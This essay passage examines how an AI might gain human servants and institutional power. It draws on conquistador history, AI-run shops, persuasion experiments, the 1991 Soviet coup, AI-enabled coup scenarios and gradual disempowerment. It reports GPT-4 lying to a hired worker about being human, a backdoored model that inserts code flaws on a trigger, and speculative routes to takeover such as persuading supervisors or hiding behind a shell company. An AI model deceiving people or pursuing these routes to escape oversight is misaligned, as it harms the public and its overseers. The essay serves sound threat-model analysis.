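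An AI could ask employees questions, but Lee thinks it would not get answers much faster than a person would. If a stranger sent odd, specific questions to half the staff, the company would notice and tell them to stop replying. He is equally doubtful about superhuman persuasion, because people listen to those they trust, preferably face to face, and an AI "starts off with no friends". Physical resources are a third limit, since even a million fast AIs with a perfect rocket design would need someone to build and test the rocket. Lee therefore expects many competing AIs in an economy not too different from today's, with no single system in charge.

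His readers found gaps in this argument. Employees of large organisations regularly fall for fraudulent emails from strangers, so the company does not always notice. An AI with money could pay people to carry out physical tasks for it. Or its owners might ask it for something powerful and fail to see the side effects, in which case it would already have the trust it needed.

That last reply is stronger now than when Lee was writing. GPT-4 was a leading model then, and Lee pictured an AI approaching people from outside. oliviahelens points out that many people now let AI answer their messages, that the American armed forces use it widely, and that some people are in romantic relationships with it. An assistant that reads a company's email every day is well placed to learn which supplier is late in winter. Lee's limits are real, but they apply to an AI that starts as an outsider, and people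 are already bringing AI into their work and personal lives.

### Six hundred men in Mexico

At least one famous newcomer took an empire in about two years, despite starting with no friends, no local knowledge and few resources. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has written about three such men: Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal with about a thousand soldiers at a time. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he explains that he was arguing against a simple model of takeovers, in which anyone who wants to take over the world first needs more power than the rest of the world combined.

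Cortés sailed from Cuba in 1519 with six hundred men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, a history textbook. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, may have had 200,000 inhabitants, and it took tribute from several million people. Cortés knew almost nothing about it, and he needed two interpreters to speak to anyone there. Malintzin, a woman whom a Maya town had given him as a slave, translated from Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language, into Maya, and a shipwrecked Spaniard translated from Maya into Spanish.

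Through them he learned that many of the Aztecs' subjects and neighbours hated them. The most important was Tlaxcala, an independent state that had been at war with the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcalans first fought Cortés and then joined him. In November 1519 he entered Tenochtitlan as a guest, with several thousand Tlaxcalans, and soon took its ruler, Moctezuma, hostage. The following spring the governor of Cuba sent an army to arrest Cortés for disobedience. Cortés defeated it and recruited most of its men.

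The people of Tenochtitlan then rose against the Spaniards, who fled by night at the end of June 1520 and lost hundreds of men and their cannon. The survivors reached Tlaxcala too weak to resist if its leaders had turned on them. Aztec envoys urged the Tlaxcalans to do so, but the Tlaxcalans sent the envoys away.

When Cortés returned to besiege the city in May 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards by his own count, after reinforcements arrived by sea. Nobody counted his indigenous allies, and estimates range from under 100,000 to about 200,000. If there were 100,000, Spaniards made up less than 1% of the force. Tlaxcalan porters had carried the parts of thirteen small warships to the lake around the city. The attackers cut off the city's food and fresh water, and it fell in August. The historians Ross Hassig and Matthew Restall stress that indigenous soldiers did most of the fighting.

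### Why the Spaniards won

The Spaniards had better weapons than the Aztecs, who had no iron, horses or guns and fought with wooden weapons edged with volcanic glass. But the Spaniards had the same advantages in June 1520, when they lost. Kokotajlo imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and going home. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico. The weapons seem to have mattered most in combination with the allies, because a few armoured men and horses could break an enemy line for thousands of Tlaxcalans to pour through.

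Disease also contributed greatly to Cortés's victory. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* ranks smallpox equally with military resources and strategy as a cause. The epidemic reached Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520, months before the siege, although the textbook dates it to 1521. Smallpox killed thousands of people, including Cuitláhuac, who had succeeded Moctezuma. It also killed many of Cortés's allies, so it weakened both sides. But Cortés gained politically, because some of the allies let him decide who should succeed their dead lords.

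Kokotajlo's critics think he underrates the role of disease. He replies that even if disease had destroyed as much as 90% of the Aztecs' strength, the Spaniards would still have beaten a far larger enemy. The critics answer that a society that has lost nine people in ten has no chain of command left and barely counts as an enemy. Both arguments use a figure that is too high for 1521. Mexico's indigenous population took about a century to fall by something like 90%, and Tenochtitlan was still organised enough in 1521 to hold out for more than two months. Disease also played no part in Albuquerque's success, although he took trading ports and not whole empires.

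Kokotajlo attributes much of Cortés's success to what he calls strategic and diplomatic cunning, which he traces more to experience than to talent. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and they had learned how to divide a society and seize its leaders. The Aztecs had never faced such people and misjudged them. But Cortés's Tlaxcalan allies had their own goal of destroying Tenochtitlan, and they may well have seen the Spaniards as useful foreign troops.

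Pánfilo de Narváez's expedition to Florida suggests how much depended on finding such allies. Narváez, who had commanded the army that failed to arrest Cortés, landed there in 1528 with the same kinds of weapons and germs as Cortés, and far more experience than Cortés had started with. He found no rich empire, and no allies like the Tlaxcalans to help him conquer one. About 300 of his men marched inland with him, and eight years later four survivors reached Mexico.

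### What Cortés commanded, and when

Much of this fits the deflationary view. Nobody has shown that Cortés was more intelligent than Moctezuma. Cortés used human methods, relied on local people for most of the work, and lost when he had too few of them. Kokotajlo himself acknowledges that Cortés's claim to speak for a great king may have been crucial in getting rulers to receive him.

But the conquest also shows that the power thesis can lead us to misjudge how dangerous someone is by looking only at what they have at the start. In 1519 Cortés commanded six hundred men, and two years later he was leading an army at least a hundred times that size. Under the power thesis, what he could do depended on what he commanded, but this doesn't explain how he came to command it. Similarly, what a person can buy today depends on her bank balance, but next year's balance depends a great deal on how good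 she is at earning money. This is a difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor's plan to let AI become more capable while keeping power away from it, because a capable system may be good at getting power.

How far an AI could repeat this is uncertain. Unlike an AI, Cortés could sit down to dinner with a ruler, and few Aztecs had any idea what he might do, whereas people have been writing about hostile machines for a century. But a current AI needs no interpreters and can learn about a country much faster than he did. Even if the case shows that a mind of ordinary human quality can gain an empire from a weak position, it does not show how much more a better mind would gain, because the Spaniards' advantages were mostly experience and equipment.

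After the victory, as Macmillan recounts, Cortés asserted Spanish authority over the peoples who had fought beside him. The Spanish crown then did much the same to him. It sent its own officials within a few years and a viceroy in 1535, and Cortés spent much of the rest of his life petitioning the king for what he thought he was owed. His skill had won the war, but Mexico went to the crown, an institution that could keep sending ships and officials after his death.

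## How could an AI gain servants and a hold on institutions?

A computer program could not win over allies in person, as Cortés did, so it would need another way to get people to work for it. Supporters of the deflationary view assume that a superintelligence would command people and institutions, but rarely explain how it would gain this command. The most likely routes are paying people, persuading them, winning their affection, and receiving authority from organisations that find the AI useful.

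To have a villain's power, an AI would need command as well as influence. A newspaper column can influence a minister, but he has not agreed to follow its advice. An officer can command a soldier, who has agreed to follow orders he has not heard yet.

### Paying people

In tests before its release in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 got a hired worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. It told the worker that it was a person with poor eyesight.

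AI agents can now hire people without pretending to be human. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* describes a website where people list their skills and hourly rates, and AI agents hire them for jobs such as making deliveries, taking photos or attending events. The workers receive cryptocurrency when they finish.

Many people are willing to do tasks for an AI. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports the platform's own count of more than 776,000 sign-ups. There is much less evidence of actual work. When the site was new, Landes's *Rent-a-Human* reported that it claimed over 70,000 people but that researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. A $40 offer for a post office pickup drew 30 applicants, but the job remained undone. On *RentAHuman*, a page published by the company's investor Y Combinator, the founder reports 500,000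 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue after two weeks. That is four cents per user per month, so even if the site kept only a tenth of each payment, the average user would have done about 40 cents' worth of work a month.

The undone errand suggests that finding willing people is easier for an AI than managing them. Someone has to choose among 30 strangers, explain the job, and check that it was done. A better AI could probably do this, since it is ordinary office work.

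An AI could hide a large plan by paying people to do many small jobs that each look innocent, since a courier does not need to agree with the sender or know what is in the parcel. But people paid by the job stop working when the pay stops, and someone else can outbid the AI for their services. They may also refuse, or call the police, once a job looks dangerous or illegal. At present, as JURIST points out, AI agents on RentAHuman usually work for a company or a developer. The person who collects the parcel is then a servant of that company or developer, and the AI passes on the instructions.

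### Earning the money

An AI that hired people for itself would need its own income. The best-documented attempts to let an AI run a business are the shops of Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems. In 2025 it helped Anthropic put a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the first phase Claudius lost money, let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes far too cheaply, and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

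For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a record of what it had paid for each item. It also made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The business then rarely had a losing week, and it opened branches in New York and London. Anthropic says it rediscovered why bureaucracy matters, because the procedures kept Claudius from repeating its mistakes.

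Appointing a second AI as chief executive helped less. It approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, a problem any organisation of copies would face. The two also nearly signed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, but a member of staff told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

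Andon Labs then had an AI agent run a shop on an ordinary street. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave Luna, another agent built on Claude, $100,000 and a corporate card. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop was down $62,000 after four months. In September a reporter from SFGate found about $60,000 of the original money left, so the two figures presumably count different things. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes the reporter, who asked Luna by telephone for a soda called Olipop and was told that the shop did not sell lollipops.

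The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports stranger mistakes by Luna, which ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. Luna also chose someone who lived in Afghanistan to paint the shopfront.

A Stockholm café that Andon Labs handed to an AI agent called Mona has also struggled. Mona runs on Google's Gemini and began with $21,000. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona arranged electricity, internet and a permit for outdoor seating, then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves. Within about a month it had spent over $16,000 and taken in $5,700, though some of the spending was on setup. By November the café still made no profit. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days,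 and that on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café's revenue. An AI with no owner would have to cover that cost before it could pay any servants.

These results reflect the difficulty of running a shop more than the limits on what an AI could earn. Many people also fail at running cafés, and Andon Labs never expected Luna's shop to make a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and stronger models have come out since. An AI that needed money would do better selling work it is good at, such as programming. Companies already earn large sums from AI systems that write code, but the companies keep the money. The main obstacle to an AI building up a fortune is that somebody else owns it and the accounts it uses.

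An AI that was good enough at hacking might steal the money instead. Theft would avoid the problem of ownership, but the victims would want their money back, and banks can freeze accounts while the police investigate. The AI would also have to keep the money hidden while spending it on people who may ask where it came from. A single theft could pay for a few errands, but paying thousands of people for years would need something closer to a legitimate business.

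### Persuading people

Persuasion needs no money, and researchers have measured it much more thoroughly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed political questions with one of 19 AI models. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A conversation moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points across all the versions of AI in the study. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people kept 36% to 42% of the original change.

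In these experiments, tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. Giving people many factual claims worked much better, though nearly 30% of the claims in the most persuasive combination were inaccurate.

In text conversations, AI has changed people's opinions more than expert human persuaders have. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in 18,978 conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics, gave them three weeks' notice and offered a top prize of £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further. The AI's effect was also 5.9 points larger than that of professional canvassers, half of whom had had at least 10,000 such conversations in their careers. Across the two main studies, none of the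 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

The AI won by writing more. It produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This fits the kind thesis, since the AI's advantage was doing a familiar thing faster. The result may therefore not carry over to spoken conversation, where nobody can deliver words that quickly.

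Most of the effect had worn off five to ten months later. The AI's influence fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

As a rough calculation, suppose an election campaign gets one voter in ten to have such a conversation, and that votes move as much as opinions do, which is generous. The result would shift by about 1.3 points if the conversations took place the day before the vote, and by about 0.2 if they took place many months earlier. A shift of 1.3 points could decide a close election, but the other side can use AI too. It would also be hard to get one voter in ten to argue with a computer for a quarter of an hour, since the people in these experiments were paid, which gave them a reason to stay.

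### From opinions to orders

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can change people's behaviour as well as their stated opinions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They ran two experiments with 14,779 people and real petitions, which people signed by going to a separate website and entering a name and an email address. A conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

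Across versions of the AI, the effect on opinions had almost no correlation with the effect on signatures. Giving people many facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign. The AI also got its extra signatures mainly from people who already supported the cause. Studies of opinion are therefore a poor guide even to small actions.

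Signing a petition takes a minute or two. One of the experiments also included a duller task, in which people could click on a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation behind the petition. Talking to the AI added an average of 2.3 clicks, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions. The result was stronger for donations in the study with the canvassers, where people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised about 15 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did. About four and a half months later, neither had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

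None of this amounts to command, because each person did a single small, respectable thing just after a friendly conversation. Nobody had to take a risk, keep a secret or obey the next message, which would be hard to test ethically. The experiments show that AI is very good at the first step of recruiting someone, but they provide almost no evidence about the later steps.

An AI might not need to persuade most people, though. Suppose one bank employee in a thousand would break the rules for a stranger with a good story. An AI that approached 3,000 of them would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But nearly 3,000 others would have refused, and any of them could report it. Lee's point that a company would notice a stranger writing to half its staff is even stronger here.

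The people whose opinions matter most to an AI may be the few who supervise it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues mention the danger that an AI with the wrong goals could use persuasion on the people who check it. The main bottleneck in mass persuasion is reaching strangers, but a supervisor talks to the system every day and has to read what it writes. This daily contact might renew the effect of a small advantage in persuasion before it wore off.

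### Attachment to a chatbot

Soldiers and church members often do hard things for little pay because they care about someone or something. In 2025, some people began doing unpaid work for chatbots. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez read hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts and found a pattern that had hardly existed before that year.

In a typical case, a ChatGPT user reports in April that an AI character with its own name and personality has "awakened". By May the user is posting long messages on its behalf. The pair then start a project, such as a website, a manifesto or a campaign for AI rights. Many such pairs also spread short prompts that bring out similar characters in other people's chatbots, or save files that would let their character continue on another company's model. By July some of these accounts post only text that the AI wrote and the user pasted in.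 When moderators remove the posts, the users often continue elsewhere.

This is closer to service than anything in the persuasion experiments. It went on for months and took effort, and people lost some of their standing with strangers and perhaps with friends. Lopez calls the relationship parasitic where it harms the user, but stresses that parasites in nature don't need intentions. A character that happens to make its users copy it will spread, while others disappear when the user closes the window. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post, observes that this comparison has so far mostly described the cases, and asks what it would predict.

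Lopez's evidence comes from people who posted in public, so it cannot show what share of users this happens to, and there was no comparison group. It is often unclear whether the user or the chatbot is leading, since a user interested in mysticism may steer a chatbot towards mystical talk as much as the chatbot steers the user. Some of the posts may also be role-play or art. The strongest predictors were heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in the occult. Such people deserve protection, but few of them run government ministries or power stations. Some of the characters wrote plans for replacing the present civilisation, but Lopez found these plans very silly.

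Attachment also depends on the company that supplies the chatbot. Most of the cases began with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Lopez suspects that an update in late March triggered them. OpenAI could change the model again at any time, but found this harder than it expected. When it replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, so many users complained that it brought the old one back for paying customers within days. Some of these users missed a familiar tool and others were grieving for a companion, but together they made the company keep an AI running without ever planning to serve it.

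### Receiving authority

An AI can gain servants without money or charm if an organisation puts it in charge of people who already follow instructions. At Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, the AI manager, Luna, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by telephone and offered some of them jobs after calls of five to fifteen minutes. It did not always mention that it was an AI unless someone asked. The Next Web quotes its explanation that this is "not something I'd lead with in a job listing". Fortune (2026) describes how the café's lead agent found a barista in much the same way. As a result, people open a shop every morning for an AI manager, which is more lasting obedience than any persuasion experiment has produced.

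They do it because Andon Labs employs them and guarantees their wages. Luna's own authority is weak. One clerk told a reporter that he sometimes ignores its instructions to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor. Another said she has to "boss the boss". Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna did nothing decisive until Andon Labs told it to look up the attendance rules it had written. It then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

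Human managers also get their authority from institutions. A bank branch manager can give orders only because the bank backs her, but she still has power. If a bank or an army backed an AI in the same way, the AI would have thousands of servants from its first day.

Matthew Butterick argues in *Domination* that an AI could dominate people this way without being especially clever. People are plentiful and easy to manipulate, so using them would be simpler than building robots. He expects such an AI to keep people content with benefits, as successful authoritarians do, and to resemble an out-of-control advertising network more than a genius. This is the power thesis in its purest form, because the AI has a great deal of power and hardly any intelligence. His argument is speculative, though, and the comparison is weak because an advertising network shapes what billions of people look at, but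 the company that owns it can quickly rewrite its rules.

For people to hand authority to an AI, it need only be useful and its work slow to check. A firm that reviews every decision its AI makes will be slower than a competitor that does not, so firms have a reason to review less as their AI gets better. Tools for delegating this authority are also becoming easier to get. In September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, an agent meant to run any company by itself, with access to the company's email, telephone and bank account.

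This route fails when the AI makes expensive mistakes or when somebody else takes over its authority. In Anthropic's shop, staff were choosing a name for the AI chief executive when an employee convinced Claudius, with no evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted the same way. Claudius soon announced that a member of staff called Mihir was the real chief executive, and the organisers had to take back control. An AI that obeys whoever is best at persuading it cannot keep a hold on an institution, and it would give people a new way to seize one.

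### Keeping everyone else out

On the deflationary view, a superintelligence's command is *privileged*, which implies that others cannot command the same people, or at least cannot overrule the superintelligence. Influence does not require such privilege, since a minister can be influenced by two AIs, a trade union and her husband in the same week. To control her ministry, an AI would have to stop her from acting on what the others tell her, and each of them has reasons to resist.

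Rival AIs can often match whatever gives one AI its hold on institutions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained an open model small enough for a laptop until it was at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. To gain a monopoly, an AI would therefore need a lead in something that institutions badly want, and would have to keep it until they had given up the alternatives. Without such a lead, it would need its rivals to cooperate with it or be copies of it. Copies are quite realistic, because if one company's model wins most of the market, a ministry, its auditors and the newspaper investigating it may all be asking the same system for advice.

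The AI's developer would also have to lose control of it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that a developer could choose which positions its models argue for, and so gain influence even if every user had equal access to the models. As long as the developer can retrain the model or cut off its users, any monopoly belongs to the developer. The AI would gain it only if the developer could no longer do these things, did not see that it should, or depended on the AI too heavily to try.

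Courts and banks deal with people and companies. Andon Labs signed the lease for Luna's shop and could close the shop at any time. An AI might avoid this dependence by acting through a company whose directors sign whatever it sends them. According to JURIST, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen warned forty years ago that a company could one day lose all its people without anyone noticing, because its products and paperwork would look the same. Such a company would pass as an ordinary one until a judge hearing a dispute wanted to question a director in person.

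A state can also send police to a data centre. To prevent that, an AI would need the police and army on its side, or a government that saw no reason to send them.

An AI would probably fail if it had to defeat its rivals, its owner, the courts and the state all at once, but it would have an easier task if institutions came to depend on it one at a time. Suppose an electricity company lets an AI balance its grid, and ten years later no longer employs anyone who can do the job. The company still has the right to switch the AI off, and the courts and police would support it, but doing so would black out the country. Another supplier could take over safely only if it had been practising on the same grid for years, and the company has little reason to pay for that while the AI keeps the power on.

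## Does needing human servants keep such an agent in check?

An AI that balanced a country's electricity grid would be hard to remove, but it would still need people to mend the cables. Those workers could go on strike, tell a newspaper what the AI had asked them to do, or start taking orders from someone else. Human rulers have always had this problem. A dictator cannot personally arrest his opponents, collect the taxes and keep the water running, so he depends on soldiers, officials and engineers who may let him down. A superintelligence that could act only through people would depend on them in the same way.

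### The Soviet coup of August 1991

On August 19, 1991, eight senior Soviet officials announced that President Mikhail Gorbachev was ill and that they were taking over. They included the heads of the army, the police and the state security service (the KGB), so they formally commanded almost every armed unit in the country. They held Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea and sent about 4,000 soldiers and several hundred tanks into Moscow.

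People further down the chain of command stopped carrying out the plotters' orders. Men from Alpha, the KGB's elite unit, surrounded the country house of Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, but let him drive to the Russian parliament. Some of the tank crews outside the parliament went over to his side. State television, which was supposed to support the plotters, showed Yeltsin standing on a tank. The plotters wanted Alpha to storm the building on the night of August 20, but its officers saw tens of thousands of people outside and refused. The next day the defence minister ordered the troops out of Moscow, and the coup was over.

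Each refusal made the next one safer. An officer who expects everyone else to obey has good reason to obey too, since he will be on the losing side if he doesn't. But once he sees Yeltsin on television and hears that some tanks have changed sides, he may decide that obeying is riskier.

One person's refusal is often not enough to stop a ruler, who can replace those who refuse as long as enough others obey. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, the general in charge of China's 38th Army, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The government arrested him and sent the army in under other commanders, and the troops killed at least several hundred people.

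### Whom a ruler has to please

Selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out in 2003, tries to explain how rulers treat the people they depend on. The selectorate is everyone who could have a say in who rules. The winning coalition is the part of it whose support the ruler needs, which might be a few hundred officers in a military dictatorship and millions of voters in a democracy.

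Suppose a ruler has $1 billion a year to spend on staying in power. If he needs 500 people, he can give each $2 million. If he needs ten million, he can give each only $100, and he will probably please them more by building roads and hospitals, which everyone else can also use. According to the theory, this is largely why democracies provide more public services.

The theory also explains why small coalitions are loyal. A supporter who helps a rival into power cannot be sure that the rival will keep him on. If the rival needs 500 people and can choose them from a selectorate of 100,000, the supporter's chance of being among them is 1 in 200, so he will put up with a lot before he changes sides. However, Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that many of the statistical results behind the theory did not hold up under a proper control for democracy, which is hard to separate from coalition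 size.

If the theory is roughly right, a superintelligence's need for human servants would mainly protect those servants. If it needed ten million workers, it would have a reason to keep them healthy and fairly content, whatever its goals were. If it needed only 500 technicians, it could pay them well and neglect everyone else.

### Keeping a plot secret

Servants can also expose a plot. If each person in it independently has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that a plot with n people stays secret is 0.99ⁿ. This is about 90% for 10 people, 37% for 100 and less than 1% for 500.

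Real conspirators do not decide independently whether to talk, because they hear the same rumours, fear the same police and work for the same boss. Suppose that half of all plots are so well run that nobody talks, and that in the other half each person has a 2% chance of talking. The average risk per person is still 1%, but a plot with 500 people now has about a 50% chance of staying secret. The table compares these two cases with 500 copies of an AI that always make the same decision.

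| Servants | People who decide independently | People who share a risk | Copies that always decide alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 50% | 99% |

For people, then, the simple formula probably makes large plots look harder to hide than they are. There is some error in the other direction, because the 1% may rise as a plot grows. A larger plot leaves more evidence behind, and a member with doubts is more likely to find someone who shares them.

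For copies of one AI, the error can be enormous. If the 1% is the chance that the model objects to the plot in principle, either all the copies will expose it or none will, so adding more copies makes no difference. But copies don't always behave alike, as the attack on HAWK showed. If the 1% comes from small random differences between conversations, the simple formula applies to copies too. Investigators could also ask a copy the same question ten thousand times, which they couldn't do with a colonel.

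In 2016 the physicist David Grimes used three exposed conspiracies to estimate that only about four in every million people involved in a conspiracy expose it each year. This is probably too low, because he counted people who did not know the secret. One of the three was the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed, and Grimes counted the whole staff of the National Security Agency, about 30,000 people, most of whom presumably knew nothing about it. His figure is also too low for conspiracies in general if it leaves out people who talked and were ignored.

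A courier who runs one harmless-looking errand for an AI cannot give away its plan, because he doesn't know it. Dividing the work this way can hide the preparations but not the seizure of power itself, since soldiers who take part in it know whom they are shooting at.

### Coups with machine servants

All these risks shrink if machines do the servants' work. If software that never leaks replaced 490 of the 500 people in the plot, the chance of the plot staying secret would rise from under 1% to about 90%. The winning coalition would also shrink from 500 people to 10.

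The one seeking power may be a person. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country. AXRP's podcast interview about the paper, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), starts with how people stage coups without AI. This is useful background because each of the paper's three mechanisms removes some of the kinds of people who stopped the Soviet plotters.

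An AI workforce could be loyal to a single leader. Human soldiers and officials usually feel some loyalty to the law, their colleagues or the public, as well as to whoever gives the orders. A president could commission AI systems that obey only him and use them to replace the officials who might object. A fairly small force of obedient machines might be enough to seize power, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stayed in its barracks.

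Another is hidden loyalty. An executive or engineer at an AI company could train its models to serve him secretly while behaving normally in tests. The company might then sell the models to ministries and armed forces unaware of this loyalty. If the models helped to train their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Part of this is already possible. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior.

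The last mechanism is exclusive access. The first people to have a much more capable system could use thousands of copies of it to plan, break into computers and design weapons before anyone else had anything similar. A general who wanted the same help from people would have to bring hundreds of experts into the plot.

As they stand today, these mechanisms would not have saved the Soviet plotters, who needed men to storm a building full of people. Machines still cannot do that reliably or hold a city afterwards. They are much closer to replacing the people who read, listen and write reports. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16 million people, or one for every 180, and even more informers. An AI that could read everyone's messages would need far fewer people. A dictator may therefore be able to replace most of his secret police long before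 his paratroopers.

### Objections to the coup argument

A plotter who replaces people with AI still depends on the AI, which may turn on him. In the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one participant argues that attempting such a coup would make it very easy for AI systems with their own goals to seize power for themselves. The plotter would have to trust the AI with the takeover, and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. This is a good reason for a careful plotter to give up the idea, but a reckless one might go ahead and lose the country to the AI.

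Competition between AIs may also hinder a plotter. If the opposition, the courts and other countries have systems about as good as his, those systems may discover the plot. But the failed Soviet coup lasted three days and a successful one can be even quicker, so he would not need a long lead. He would need no lead at all if the same company supplied both sides with systems secretly loyal to him.

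Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think developers and governments can prevent such coups. They want companies to train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, outside experts to check the systems for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to share access to the most capable ones. If this worked, the similarity between copies would become a safeguard. A ruler can replace one disobedient general, as China did in 1989, but if a million copies of an AI all refused an illegal order, he would have no one to replace them with.

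He could still have the model retrained. The protection therefore lasts only while he does not control the people who train it, or while others can see what those people are doing. The law has a similar weakness, since a court may declare a coup illegal, but somebody still has to arrest the president.

### An economy with no people in it

People could also lose control without anyone plotting to take it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, described an early version of this in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to feed their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother wants a car to drive her child to football practice.

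The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with machines, because each change raises its profits. A fund run by an algorithm buys the shares. The batteries now go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If the same happened everywhere, the economy could keep growing, and perhaps spread into space, without doing anything anybody wanted.

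Alexander himself objects that companies exist to sell things to people, or to other companies that do, and that the final owners should be people, however many funds own one another. But he describes ways this could fail by accident. A company that makes mining robots from steel and a company that mines steel with robots could trade with each other forever. Or each company in a long chain might serve its customer slightly badly. If each of a hundred companies passed on 99% of what the one before it wanted, only 37% would remain, by the same arithmetic as for the hundred conspirators.

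He did not expect any of this to happen, because he thought a superintelligence would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone had time to build such an economy around it. He also left open how much of an economy could drift away from human wants.

### Why states and economies serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) turns this sort of story into a general argument. It argues that people control the economy, culture and the state partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and deciding what to buy. But these systems also serve people because they need people to run them, and this second kind of influence would disappear if AI did the work better and more cheaply.

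A state funded by income tax has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them healthy. It also needs them as clerks and soldiers, and soldiers may refuse orders to shoot at their neighbours. If the state could tax AI companies instead and use machines as clerks and soldiers, it would lose these reasons to treat its citizens well. It might still hold elections, but ignoring the results would be much less risky.

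Culture has a similar safeguard. An idea that stops its followers from working or raising children tends to die out with them. If machines did the work and also wrote most of what people read, a ruinous idea could last much longer.

The three systems can also weaken one another. Companies that no longer need workers can lobby the state to change the law, and AI-written news can persuade voters to accept the change. A government that held back might fall behind its rivals. Each step could be legal and even popular.

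The best evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil instead of taxing their citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government that lives off AI with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says that most people in these countries live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which spend much of their oil money on public jobs and free health care. But neither country lets its citizens choose their rulers, so the comparison better supports the fear that people would lose influence than the fear that they would starve.

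Norway also relies partly on oil income and is still a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that the order of events matters. But all four countries still need their citizens to work. No state has ever been able to do without human labour, so these cases show the effect of needing people less but cannot show what happens when a state does not need them at all.

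### Would ownership protect people?

Davidson, who co-wrote the coup paper, doubts much of this. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that people may stop earning wages but notes that somebody will still own the machines. If AIs earn nothing, all the income from their work goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition between easily copied workers may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left. People with money could still decide what the economy produces.

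Few people own much capital, so Davidson expects power to end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials. But he does not see how they would then lose that power unless their AI systems had goals of their own. A president or the head of an AI company could ask an honest AI where events were heading, and there would be few enough of these people that they could agree to stop. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with bad goals.

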